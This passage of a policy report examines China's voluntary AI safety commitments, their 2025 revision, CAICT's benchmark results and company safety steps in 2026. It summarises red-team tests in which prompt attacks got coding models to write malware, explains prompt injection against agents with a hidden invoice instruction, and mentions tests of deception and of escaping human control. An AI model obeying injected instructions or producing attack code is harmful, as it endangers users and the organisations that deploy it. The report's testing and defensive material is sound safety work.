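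A table in the same report compares the safety frameworks of 12 developers that signed the Seoul Commitments, none of them Chinese. Of the alliance's original signatories, only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI could have been included. Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of the existing frameworks uncertain and note that outside checks on compliance remain limited.

Chinese accounts have made the foreign reception sound warmer. In the *China Daily* article *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, Xu (2026) wrote that the international report "highlighted" China's governance framework alongside the 17 companies' commitments, which overstates one neutral sentence in the report. In the July 2025 announcement reposted by Secrss, CAICT claimed that foreign peers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai had highly praised the companies' voluntary commitments and their results, but it didn't name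 any of those peers.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. This is a more direct test than comparing the wording of their promises. The institute gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, and called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". DeepSeek had signed the Chinese commitments, and xAI had signed the Seoul ones.

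## Company disclosures, the 2025 revision and the 2026 agent pledge

CAICT had given the signatories until 15 March 2025 to describe their safety work. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and the AIIA presented the disclosures on a new website, which lists the signatories and briefly summarizes 43 practices for carrying out the six commitments. The practices cover the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. CAICT counted 18 companies that had disclosed their work.

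Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about the conference, calls the disclosures "relatively generic," with little about any individual company. The disclosures do not show how strict DeepSeek's baseline is or what Baidu's red team found.

The site also listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is known mainly for building large models, and Moonshot and StepFun were still missing. The total was still 22 in January 2026. If all 18 companies that made disclosures were signatories, the other four had disclosed nothing, perhaps because they had only just joined.

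In July 2025, CAICT said it would use disclosure and testing to put the promises into practice. Six months later, its report still described testing as something the industry could do in future to verify the disclosures. Until then, outsiders had only CAICT's summary of the companies' own claims.

The same report is more informative where it names companies as examples of good practice. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks. iFlytek audits the code of its model-training platform and runs penetration tests on it, and a Tencent laboratory has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for vulnerabilities. Alibaba sets requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life. These measures fit the commitments on risk management and infrastructure. But CAICT's example of a company deciding how much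 frontier risk to accept is OpenAI, which is not a signatory.

### The 2025 Framework

On 26 July 2025, at the same conference, Yu Xiaohui of CAICT led the release of a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another MIIT think tank joined him. CnAISDA hosted the session. The network had launched in Paris that February as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget and worked mainly on international engagement.

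Concordia AI found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth, on frontier research, now includes a promise to assess how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse "in high-risk scenarios". The text defines neither phrase. Yu warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so he may well have had these weapons in mind. But a company could choose a much milder scenario and still keep the promise.

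The revision also dropped AI agents and embodied AI from the sixth commitment, along with the promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in such systems. That phrase was the closest the 2024 Commitments came to mentioning the danger of humans losing control of an AI system, so the new sixth commitment is weaker on that danger, though it is stronger on misuse.

Under the new seventh commitment, companies promise to take part in international discussions on AI safety and to share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise public education and skills training to help narrow the global gap in access to AI. Companies can easily fulfil much of this commitment by attending conferences.

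The Chinese and English versions differ on whose trust the promises should win. In the Chinese preamble, self-discipline is key to gaining "social trust" (社会信任), meaning the trust of society, while in the English version it is a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community". This could be a loose translation, but it suits an organisation whose main job is to speak to foreigners. Someone who reads only the English would overestimate how far the Framework was written for an international audience.

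The Framework still has no risk thresholds and no promise to halt, which is surprising given who launched it. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for developers that sets early warning indicators and red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and other dangers. An accompanying report tested 18 models against them. Chinese institutions therefore had an example to work from, and one of them helped launch the company commitments, but the companies' text did not adopt it.

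### Was DeepSeek absent?

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that DeepSeek and other key companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". DeepSeek was the best-known signatory abroad, so its withdrawal, if it happened, would suggest that the promises were already losing support. A reader replied that the "second round" was only the alliance's plan for follow-up work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out its first-round commitments.

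The Framework's preamble names the members of CnAISDA, which are research institutions and think tanks, as the parties launching the commitments. CAICT's announcement of the Framework names institutions that took part in the release but no company that signed. DeepSeek's absence would be a bad sign only if other companies had been listed as signatories to the new text. The list on the disclosure site shows the five newcomers joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek.

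But the Framework is a full set of promises in the first person plural, not just a work plan, and it calls itself a code of conduct. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to implement it, but did not explain whether signing the 2024 text made a company a party to the 2025 one. CAICT's report gives the number of companies that made disclosures but not their names, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek was among them. There is also no evidence that DeepSeek left or that it accepted the two revised points.

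### What CAICT's tests found

CAICT's tests are a better guide to the models than the companies' own summaries. In November 2025, CAICT published full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which had all promised to red-team their models. According to Concordia AI, CAICT rated two of the models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable.

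CAICT looked for both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. It set three kinds of task: writing a program from a description (text-to-code), rewriting an existing program (code-to-code) and explaining one (code-to-text). CAICT builds its test set for coding models from fragments of real open-source projects and adds prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages and uses 13 methods of attack.

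The text-to-code results were the most worrying. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

These figures, which come from the sponsor of the commitments, show that models were often easy to misuse even though their developers had promised to test them. They don't prove that any of the three companies broke its promise, because the commitments allow a developer to release a model even if its red team found the same weaknesses.

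On 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. By then the test bank held more than a million items, about twice as many as at the end of 2024. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the new version adds tests of

- frontier safety, including deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields;
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport;
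- agents and the platforms that run them.

This is a notable change, since CAICT had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority less than three months earlier. It also partly fills the gap Colville identified in the red-teaming promise, because CAICT now has a list of catastrophic dangers to test for, although the commitments still do not require companies to use it.

The new benchmark's published results so far cover much less than its plan. In 2025 CAICT published results only on coding models and on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse malicious tasks reliably. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and Concordia AI thought it was unclear when the rest would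 follow.

Chinese authorities also began work on a state-led safety benchmark in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which have more to do with everyday product reliability than with catastrophe.

### The pledge and the guide on agents

In early February 2026, about six months after the Framework dropped the subject of agents, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of agent safety commitments led by the AIIA. Concordia AI mentions them in one sentence, without naming the companies or listing the promises, so its account leaves unclear whether the pledge restored the dropped clause on uncontrollable systems. It treats the pledge as part of work on agents that the alliance had begun before the open-source agent OpenClaw became popular. The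 pledge was therefore probably not a response to alarm about OpenClaw, although MIIT's vulnerability database issued its first warning about the software on 5 February.

Official concern then grew quickly. In mid-March China's computer emergency response team warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The Ministry of State Security published its own manual a week later. The AIIA collected good practice from cloud companies that host OpenClaw and tested the security of their services.

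The alliance's Safety Governance Committee also wrote a guide to deploying OpenClaw and similar agents. Its three principles are that an agent's operations should be trustworthy, its permissions controllable and its risks traceable. The guide covers what each principle requires of the provider and the user when they install, run and retire an agent, and it ends with a checklist.

If a company uses an agent to process invoices, for example, the provider should isolate the agent from the rest of the company's systems at installation, turn off high-risk tools by default and give the agent only the permissions it needs. The company should check these settings. If an attacker sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to transfer money to a new account and the agent tries to obey, a person must confirm the transfer before it goes through. The attempt should trigger an alarm, and a designated administrator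 should be ready to stop the agent, cancel its passwords and keys, and cut off the machine it runs on. When the agent is retired, the company should test that the old keys no longer work and keep the important logs for at least six months.

The guide is far more practical than the December 2024 commitments because an auditor could verify most of the items on its checklist. It also covers one form of loss of control, in which an attacker takes over one agent and uses it to reach others that trust it. But it advises only on installing and running agents. It does not address whether a developer should release a dangerous model, and it lets organisations choose the controls that suit them.

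### Company safety measures in 2026

The commitments were the most concrete result of CnAISDA's session at the 2025 World AI Conference. A year later, the government's own projects dominated the event. Xi Jinping gave the keynote, and the main developments listed in DigiChina's *Forum* include the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and a new initiative from the CAC and the planning commission.

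Several leading developers took visible safety steps in the following months. The table compares these steps with the promises each company had made. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), reports all of the steps except ByteDance's, which appears in the October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

| Company | Step | Signed the 2024 Commitments | Signed the Seoul Commitments |
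|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Security reviews before a staged release of GLM-5.3's weights | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance | A new safety department | Through a subsidiary | No |
| Moonshot | Reduced cyber capabilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro | No | No |
| Tencent | An 81-page system card for Hy4, with outside tests of frontier risks | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | An outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | Yes | No |
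| Alibaba | New guardrails for its flagship model, with a more powerful version kept closed | Yes | No |

In August 2026 Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. This decision bears most directly on the promise of "appropriate" measures for open-source releases. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese developer had publicly withheld weights for safety reasons before. Zhipu also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, so the delay gave Zhipu time to find problems while it could still fix them.

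Moonshot went further by changing what its model learned. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, though it still beat its predecessor. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it aimed to avoid open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

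That aim is close to a risk threshold, but one that rises with the frontier whenever a competitor releases a better model. Moonshot, which announced it, is on neither list of signatories. Government pressure is one possible explanation. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting tools that find vulnerabilities. But Moonshot must have filtered its training data well before then, so the draft rules are more likely to have influenced the announcement than the model.

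Tencent's system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and test results, is the clearest advance in transparency. Thorbecke writes that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in such a document. Commitment V covers the disclosure of safety measures and of models' limits and risks, but not the publication of outside evaluations. Thorbecke attributes the companies' recent steps to the debate abroad and to growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI and a September policy framework added loss of control to its list of risks. She does not mention the alliance's commitments.

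Such documents were rare before the autumn of 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the companies had published safety results specific to the model for 31 releases, and only nine of those had results by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

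Seven of the nine companies, all except Moonshot and StepFun, had signed the 2024 Commitments. The survey is a poor measure of whether they kept them, because it includes models from before the signing and because Commitment II requires companies to test their models, not to publish the results. But Commitment V does require companies to disclose their safety measures and warn of risks, and silence about 95 percent of releases is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise.

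AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, and called compliance elsewhere patchy. Zhipu has since come closest with its delayed release of GLM-5.3. But the central promise was to publish a safety framework with thresholds, and accounts of the release describe reviews and safeguards but mention no level of danger at which Zhipu would have withheld the weights permanently. Thorbecke's account of companies that became more serious about safety does not mention the other two signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI.
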